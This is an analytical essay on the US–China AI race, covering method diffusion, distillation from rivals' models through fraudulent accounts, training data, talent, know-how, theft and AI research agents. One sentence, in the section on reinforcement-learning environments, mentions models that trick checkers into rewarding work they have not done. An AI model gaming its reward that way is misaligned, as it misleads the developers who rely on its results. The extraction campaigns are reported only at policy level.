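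A published method rarely works in another developer's model without changes. "Hyper-connections", for example, are a published way to widen the path that carries information from one layer of a network to the next. When DeepSeek stacked many layers this way, training often became unstable. The method multiplies the signal by a table of numbers at each layer, and over many layers the signal can grow out of control. For V4, DeepSeek restricted the tables to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so that they can't amplify the signal. DeepSeek got the idea of hyper-connections from the original paper but had to do further research to make it work at scale.

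A follower may also conclude that a good method doesn't work because it tried the wrong settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an older procedure for updating the weights, when they used large batches of data. Other researchers have since found settings under which SGD performs nearly as well as its modern replacement. Methods also overlap, as the 7.9-fold combined gain showed, so a developer has to test a new one together with everything already in its recipe.

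Barnett's catalogue contains two cases that allow a comparison between the compute used to invent a method and the compute used to adapt it. American researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 operations to develop a way to train models to fill in missing text, which they published in 2022. DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22, about 30% more, to validate the method. For multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, DeepSeek's experiments with its own version took 45% as much compute as the original paper's. These figures understate the compute used for invention, because the inventors' papers don't count failed attempts. But the comparison helps explain why Z.ai and MiniMax still use most of their research compute for experiments. The new training run takes additional compute.

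### Borrowing in both directions

Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, seven came wholly or partly from the United States, six from China and four from elsewhere. Of the 24 listed for Llama 3, Meta's flagship model, the only Chinese one is rotary position encoding, which tells a model how far apart two tokens are. On this count, DeepSeek borrowed far more from Americans than Meta did from the Chinese. The count only goes up to 2024, before DeepSeek's best-known papers had much time to spread.

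More recent evidence is mostly about whole models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details about their training, so it is hard to know which Chinese methods they use. They could adopt DeepSeek's methods, which are published, and adopting one would cancel the efficiency advantage it gave DeepSeek.

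### Which advances give a lasting lead

The lead a developer gets from an exclusive method depends on how large the gain is and how long the method stays exclusive. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a method that doubles it gives a lead of ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months. Most individual improvements are smaller, and published ones are available to everybody. Reasoning was a much larger gain, but rivals had it within months of o1-preview's release.

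Methods that help more at larger scale give a longer-lasting advantage, because the developer with the most chips still benefits most after everyone has copied them. That advantage comes from compute, so it lasts as long as the developer has the most chips.

A leader can also keep a method to itself for longer if its product reveals little about the method. Users could see that o1 reasoned before answering, but a cheaper way to pretrain a model may leave no visible trace. Developers shared a 7.5-fold efficiency gain, but Mertens and colleagues infer from the differences between companies that a further part of the gain is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people assume.

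Buck and Anders doubt that the companies have many big secrets of this kind. They point out that open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data, and that Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. They guess that everything an employee learns inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing public information 2.5 months early. That guess is about information useful for AI safety, so it doesn't directly measure a competitor's lag. They also warn that open-weight developers probably train heavily on the outputs of stronger models, in which case their methods are further behind than their test scores.

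## Data and training on a rival's outputs

Two developers with equal chips and the same published methods can build quite different models if one has better data. Whenever a leader sells access to its model, competitors gain some of that advantage because they can train on the model's outputs.

### The data that developers keep private

Developers' pretraining text differs mainly in how they clean the public web and what they add to it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on how training data shapes what models can do, gives the example of Alibaba, which gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematics, some of it machine-written, for Qwen2.5-Math. Good curation is valuable, but much of it is public. In Patel and Han's small experiments, newer datasets helped more than newer recipes, and anybody could download those datasets.

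Expert-written tasks cost more. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay specialists in mathematics, science, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and these companies sell the results to AI developers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, puts their earnings in the billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, so the leading developers probably spend much less on expert data than on compute. The author thinks China has enough qualified people to build a similar industry quickly if its developers needed one.

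Reinforcement learning environments are harder to copy, because a finished model's answers don't reveal the tasks and checking programs that trained it. The same author considers them the real bottleneck. A developer needs many different environments, with checkers that rarely make mistakes and that a model can't trick into rewarding work it hasn't done. DeepSeek now uses AI agents to build environments in bulk, so building them may come to depend more on compute and less on labour.

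Records of real use show a company where its model fails. They do not seem to give a decisive and lasting advantage, since the number of users a company has is a poor guide to how good its models are. OpenAI spent roughly three times as much as Anthropic on serving users in 2025, but their models were about equally capable by September 2026. Anthropic spent 150 times as much on serving as Z.ai, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by only about six months. However, spending on serving is a rough measure of how much useful data a company gets, and Z.ai may have gained indirectly from other companies' user records by training on their models' outputs.

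### Uneven skills and uneven data

Language models can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* traces this unevenness to gaps in the training data. For software, the essay counts 28 million public code repositories, with more than a billion saved changes and 500 million merged proposals a year, many with the discussion attached. Models can therefore learn from mistakes and corrections as well as finished programs. Models improved at mathematics later, after developers searched the web for exercises and generated more. Laboratory science is harder because papers leave out most failed experiments, and checking a claim often means running a real experiment.

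This view fits ByteDance's strength in video generation, since the company runs Douyin, one of the world's largest video apps. But computers can also check answers easily in code and mathematics, as reinforcement learning requires, so success in those fields doesn't settle whether plentiful examples or easy checking matters more. At least one skill didn't come from examples, since DeepSeek trained a version of R1 to reason at length by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked reasoning.

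Either way, a follower that lacks a skill can often get examples of it from a model that has it. The essay concludes that no company selling access to its model can stay ahead for long.

### How distillation works

The developer first chooses a skill and collects a large set of prompts that exercise it. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, and the developer throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training minimises

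**loss = −Σ ln p(token the teacher wrote)**

where p is the probability that the student gave to that token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the answers. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Lowering the loss makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Distillation originally referred only to training a student model to copy a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, as in the 2015 method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial services don't expose those probabilities. A competitor gets only the text, and learns less from each answer.

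Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). One of the papers, from November 2024, describes a small project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to reuse the results of one expensive query.

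Besides collecting worked answers, a follower can use the teacher model to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, invent new tasks, or clean up text the follower already owns. American companies do all this with their own models, often to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The technique takes some skill, because answers from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse in ways researchers don't expect.

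### What distillation saves

DeepSeek ran a clear public test of distillation when it trained four Qwen models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compiled the scores below. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
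| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25% on average, it keeps only about a fifth of the teacher's margin over guessing, while the largest student keeps four-fifths. Small students seem to learn how to work through problems more easily than they learn knowledge. The table doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, though, because the larger Qwen models were already better before distillation.

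Epoch AI estimated the saving by comparing the pretraining compute of distilled models with what a model would need to reach the same scores without distillation. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Because the two results differ so much, neither test is a good guide to overall capability, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual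 recall.

One of these examples measures savings in tokens and the other in parameters. Epoch AI concludes that they "weakly suggest" a several-fold saving in compute across a broad set of skills. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept all the teacher's abilities.

### The accusations and the replies

Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a June letter to the US Senate, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model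 capabilities*. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed a further campaign to Moonshot in September.

| Company accused | Anthropic's announcement | Claude exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, vision |
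| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | agent work, software engineering |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | over 23 million | not given |

The US government made its broadest accusation of distillation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies dated the campaigns from at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

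In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, collected the evidence in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Its headline total of more than 44.8 million exchanges comes entirely from Anthropic's February and June figures, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified those figures.

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses, campaigns for tighter export controls against them, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) linked the dispute to investors' doubts about whether a frontier lead is defensible. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, partly from technical records of who was using its service, but outsiders can't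 inspect those records. OpenAI also competes with the accused companies, and the three agencies belong to a government that restricts chip sales to China.

The accused companies have given few answers in public. Alibaba didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee named Randy Xian replied sarcastically that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange and outside experts' objections that officials had shown no proof and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian counted from 1 July, but scaling01 notes that Fable 5 first launched 37 days before Kimi K3. That is still far too short to train a model of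 that size from scratch, but it is long enough to collect answers for the last stages of training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models before that. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

China's commerce ministry responded to US claims about distillation by calling it a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had already made a similar accusation against American companies in July, as AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI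 and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific promises.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

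The amounts of text are large enough to matter. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the February figures imply 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion, and Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion. According to Interconnects, the larger amount could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. It also describes distillation as a way to get more compute, because the leader's chips generate the answers, but that saving looks small. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4 needs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so 400 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than half a percent of V4's pretraining run. Even if chips are ten times less efficient at generating text than at training, the follower gains much more from the quality of the answers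 than from the saved compute.

The evidence is weak for DeepSeek. According to Interconnects, 150,000 exchanges with Claude are negligible for a model like V4 and probably came from a small team experimenting. DeepSeek has the best-known technical papers of the companies involved and took the least from Claude by Anthropic's count. But OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek, so Claude isn't its only possible source.

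The main argument against a large role for distillation is that reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, and a competitor's answers are a poor substitute. According to Interconnects, generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* attributes the real jumps in capability to reinforcement learning and describes distilled answers as mostly a way to get it started. A developer without distilled answers can let its model try each problem many times and train on the successes. The version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone worked, though it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly. The author's company also distils from other models, so he has some stake in the practice as well as experience with it.

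However, reinforcement learning still needs tasks and grades, and a stronger model can supply both. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers in general use it to generate tens of thousands of tasks. If good environments and reliable checking are the bottleneck, as the Zyphra researcher believes, these tasks and grades may now be the most valuable thing a follower takes, though it would still have to pay for the training itself.

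Chinese developers' own inventions are weaker evidence than they appear that their models' abilities don't come from distillation. DeepSeek's attention methods greatly reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but they don't explain where a model's coding skill came from, and a company can invent an efficient design and still train it on a competitor's outputs. Better evidence would be a skill in which a model outperforms those it was supposedly distilled from. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 against the White House's claim that distilled models never match the full performance of the original. A distilled model can in principle overtake the original. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects credits much of this to distillation from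 unreleased versions of Opus.

Timing also counts against distillation as the main cause. SCSP estimates that the American lead over China on the ECI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that the US agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. However, developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, so earlier distillation may have contributed to the narrowing. The gap might also have grown further without the later campaigns. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't show what caused it.

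Distillation probably accounts for a substantial minority of the catch-up, mostly in post-training and more for MiniMax and Moonshot than for DeepSeek. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, proposes measuring this share for each release, but so far there are only rough guesses.

### What restricting it would do to the lag

Developers have tried several ways to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares what it finds with other companies, checks some customers more strictly, and is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also limited users' ability to edit past conversations.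 The US government had done less by then, and had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

Under the lag formula, if distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by M, losing access to distillation adds ln M / g years to the lag, where g is the yearly growth of ln E. The table uses two of the growth rates from earlier sections.

| Compute saving from distillation | Added lag if E grows 15-fold a year | Added lag if E grows 50-fold a year |
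|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 2-fold | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 3-fold | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 5-fold | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

A follower that can no longer distill a rival's models falls back once, by a few months. It then advances at its old rate, as long as its compute keeps growing and its methods keep improving as before.

Anthropic's own estimate is higher. In July its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At 15-fold growth, the extra six to nine months would make distillation worth a factor of about four to eight. Chhabra didn't explain how he reached his figures, and they are hard to reconcile with the compute gap. At that growth rate,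 the measured lags are only three to six months shorter than a tenfold compute deficit would predict, and distillation explains only part of that difference. Chhabra could still be right if the compute gap is much larger than tenfold, or if distillation also makes up for weaker data.

Followers would also find substitutes. They could pay human experts, use their own older models as teachers, or distil from each other's open-weight models. Moonshot has reportedly begun using Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If the next-best teacher is two months behind the best, the follower loses much less than it would from a complete cut-off. A reasonable guess is that tighter safeguards at one or two companies would add a month or two to the lag, and an effective block by every leading developer two to five months. Keeping the strongest models from the public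 would add more, because followers would have no access to their outputs.

The first real test of safeguards against distillation began this autumn. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards, according to one anonymous source. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too. These accounts suggest that distillation still matters to both companies, but they don't give the size of the effect. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, so any further delay will have at least two possible causes. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design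 lets it perform like models three or four times that size.

Leading developers are unlikely to completely prevent rivals from training on their models' outputs while selling those models to the public. Interconnects says prevention would be almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic argues that preventing distillation and restricting chip sales support each other, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Hiding models' reasoning and checking customers' identities also inconvenience the ordinary customers whose payments fund the leaders' next models.

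## Talent and tacit know-how

A developer with plenty of chips, published methods and good data still needs people who know how to turn them into a model. That know-how includes keeping training runs stable, judging which results from small experiments will hold at large scale, and building the software that keeps tens of thousands of chips busy. A company can fix a shortage of talent by hiring bright graduates, but know-how takes years of practice to build unless the company can hire people who already have it.

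### Knowledge that written instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins by observing that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of many diseases from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has practised applying it to patients. An engineer who has read about unstable training runs but never rescued one is in much the same position. People do teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by discovering through their own effort something the teacher couldn't tell them.

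MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to a large technical project. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave their work top priority, and they set out only to copy the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that this took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain's attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

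Missing know-how doesn't explain all of the delay. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, roughly like an AI developer that has the recipe but not the chips. An American experiment from the 1960s also suggests that outsiders can figure out a good deal on their own. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. However, they never had to build it, and when they wanted to test an idea, experienced bomb designers worked out the result for them.

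Know-how is probably easier to rebuild in AI than in weapons design, because an AI developer can run small experiments every day and learn from each one. Releasing an open-weight model also passes on some know-how, since other developers get a working model and not just a description of one. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article from early 2026, relays claims from people in the industry that other Chinese developers build on DeepSeek's open models. One person said that months of their own experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The claims are anonymous, and the newsletter also gives evidence that these developers do their own development work. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 by starting from its own base model and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens.

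### Pay

Pay gives a rough idea of which companies can attract talent. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI says the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power, but its dollar figures look like they were simply converted at about seven yuan to the dollar. Prices are lower in China, so the real gap is probably smaller than Epoch AI says.

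Press reports in 2025 put some of Meta's offers to established researchers above $100 million each, hundreds of times a junior salary. Part of that premium is probably for know-how, but employers may also be paying to get a famous name that attracts other recruits or to harm a competitor.

High pay at the leading companies doesn't show that talent gave them their lead. Companies with more chips and revenue can pay more, and researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. So a leader would probably have many of the best researchers even if its lead came entirely from compute.

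### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is a useful test of whether a follower needs people who have worked at the leading American companies. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) repeats the analysis with the papers on V3.2 and V4 added.

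| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Whole recorded career in China, where known | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Core team, on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Core team's median citations | about 700 | 1,200 |

A year at an American university wouldn't teach anyone how to keep a trillion-parameter training run going, because universities don't have the chips for one. DeepSeek's engineers probably learned most of that by doing it in China. If so, a follower can build its own know-how without hiring people from the leader, though the careers data don't show how much time this took DeepSeek.

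Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also appear on the first five, so if both counts of the core team used the same rule, DeepSeek kept the whole team together. Accumulating know-how requires that kind of continuity. However, author lists can credit people who have since left, and AI Proem reported rumours that competitors had poached some of DeepSeek's critical staff. The rise in citations is weaker evidence about the team, because much of it probably comes from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers.

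Other Chinese companies have hired experienced people directly. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead ByteDance's model research, and Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent the same year.

It is less clear how many Chinese researchers return home from the United States. The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Both can be true, because the Hoover sample includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. It leaves out everyone who stayed in America and joined OpenAI or Google, so it can't reliably show how many return. Hoover also reports that longer stays in the United States didn't make researchers less likely to return, but only 13 of the DeepSeek authors had spent five years or more there.

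### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's experience in 2025 is about as close to a natural experiment on talent and know-how as the industry has come. Its Llama 4 models disappointed that year even though it had plenty of chips, a long-established research group and the same published methods as everyone else. That summer it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and recruited dozens of researchers, many from OpenAI and Google.

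Meta's models improved a lot after the hiring began. In April 2026, roughly ten months later, Muse Spark was about two months behind the record. By 2 September, a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta announced its stronger Muse Wonder models on 12 October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged that on traditional benchmarks the Muse Wonder models were behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

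They look weaker on less familiar tests. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models between them. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). That may understate what Meta can do, because its more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, came top in one of the index's nine tests.

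The recovery can't be credited to the hiring alone. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) describes the new models as a test of Meta's spending on both its research team and its computing infrastructure. Meta trained them in Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data centre, and its AI laboratory had about four times as many chips at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. It also had new managers and a new relationship with a major data supplier.

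Meta's earlier failure is better evidence, because the company had far more chips than it used to train the flagship model it never released. Either it lacked know-how or it managed what it had badly. Its recovery suggests that a very rich company can fix such a problem in less than a year, at least well enough to get within a few months of the frontier.

The researchers Meta recruited with high pay may leave, though their colleagues will keep whatever they learned from them. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, left in September after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse assistant.

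### What would count as evidence of know-how

Know-how is the hardest of the five inputs to measure. Analysts can count chips, compare published methods and test a dataset by training on it, but they can only infer know-how from the part of a capability gap that those inputs leave unexplained. A secret algorithm, hidden data, poor management or bad luck would leave the same unexplained gap. Luck may account for much of it, since Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models even after allowing for who built them.

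Know-how is also difficult to separate from compute. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern (2024) guessed that mainland China already had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but scattered in small groups. He argued that chips matter for frontier training only if one developer has them in one place, fully connected and debugged. Connecting and debugging them takes know-how, so some of what looks like a shortage of compute may be a shortage of engineers who have built a large cluster before. Gwern wrote the essay as a deliberately extreme case against Chinese AI. He was too pessimistic about Chinese inventions, as DeepSeek's R1 showed two months later, but his prediction that Chinese models would always be "just 6 months behind" has held up well.

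The most convincing evidence that talent and know-how matter would be a company that trails for a long time despite having ample compute, published methods and money for data. Meta fitted that description in 2025, and xAI has in 2026, with Grok 5 many months late despite the company's enormous data centres. Google is harder to explain. It has nearly as many chips as OpenAI and can hardly be short of able people, yet its best model was eight points behind the leader on the October index. It may lack some narrower skill, such as training models for long agent tasks, or it may have put its effort into other things.

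Movements of whole teams would be even more informative. If know-how matters, a company that hires an experienced team should speed up without any change in its chips. Whether the company that loses the team slows down depends on how many of the remaining staff have the same skills. OpenAI lost researchers to Meta in 2025 but was still far ahead of Meta on the October index, so the losses did no obvious lasting damage, as we would expect if know-how isn't strictly a rival good. In that case, poaching spreads know-how more than it moves it, and narrows the gap between the companies.

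### Non-competes and trade secrets

Non-compete clauses, which stop departing employees from joining a competitor for a time, are the most direct way to keep know-how from leaving with them. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year, and Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes nationwide in April 2024, but a Texas court struck the rule down that August. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the law still varies by state.

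Wider use of non-competes would probably lengthen one American company's lead over another, but not by much. If inside knowledge is worth only about 2.5 months, as Buck and Anders guess, most of what an employee knows about unpublished work would lose its value before a one-year ban ended. The employee's practical skill would stay valuable, but nobody in the field could use it during that year. The leaders also hire from each other, so the bans would slow them down too.

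Californian companies rely on trade-secret law instead, which protects documents much better than know-how. In the best-known case, Google's self-driving company, Waymo, sued Uber in 2017 over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left Waymo. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, then a presidential pardon. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, while Waymo went on to run a large robotaxi service. The files and a leading engineer weren't enough to put Uber ahead, though the lawsuit and a fatal crash in 2018 also set it back.

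Recent AI trade-secret cases have had mixed outcomes. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while setting up his own company in China. In another case, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. A judge dismissed xAI's first complaint in February 2026 because it described what the former employees had done but not any misconduct by OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to file a new version.

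These cases are weak evidence of how much the stolen material was worth to a competitor, because prosecutors have to prove that someone took a secret, not that it helped them build a better model. A court can order an engineer to return files, but the law does little about the most valuable things an engineer takes along, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running.

### Immigration

According to the Hoover Institution's summary, Zegart and Johnston conclude from their data that export controls may slow Chinese AI but won't stop it, because China has so many capable researchers. They also conclude that visa restrictions on Chinese students could backfire by speeding up the training of talent in China.

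The argument about visas depends mainly on how many students stay. Suppose 80 of every 100 Chinese AI students in America would stay there to work. Turning all 100 away would deprive American companies of 80 researchers and leave those 80 available to Chinese companies. China would lose only the American training of the 20 who would have gone home. If most students returned, turning them away could hurt China more than America, but the DeepSeek sample can't be used to estimate the share who return.

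American visa policy would not have affected the 145 DeepSeek authors who, as far as the records show, have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 who had some American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, but a few heavily cited authors can raise an average a great deal. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign engineers. The order was initially for one year. The leading AI companies can easily afford the fee for a researcher they badly want, so it is a bigger obstacle for universities and start-ups, where many researchers get their early experience.

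### Security against theft

Theft can close a gap faster than hiring, but how much depends on what the thief gets. Stolen weights are a finished model that the thief can run at once. Stolen code and internal notes are more like the atomic bomb plans that Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union. They would save a follower many failed experiments, but the follower would still have to adapt the methods.

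Developers can limit theft by restricting who can access the weights, dividing projects so that few people know the whole recipe, and vetting staff more carefully. These measures also slow the leading developer down, because know-how spreads when people work together and discuss what went wrong. It makes sense to protect the weights most strictly, since a thief can use them immediately and few researchers need their own copy. Security may matter more as AI systems take over research work, because judgement that used to exist only in engineers' heads would then be partly in a model's weights, which a thief can copy.

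## AI systems that do AI research

Until recently, a developer that wanted more research done had to hire more researchers. It can now also run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and interpret the results. A developer can therefore use compute to get more research done, and use its current model to help build the next one.

AI research labour is cheap. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave the same research problems to AI models and human experts. An attempt cost $282 on average for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Chip time for the experiments made up at most $100 of each amount.

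A shortage of engineers matters less to a developer that can buy research labour at these prices. But agents use chips that the developer also needs for experiments and customers, and the underlying model limits what an agent can do. A leading developer can also use its best model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### The feedback loop

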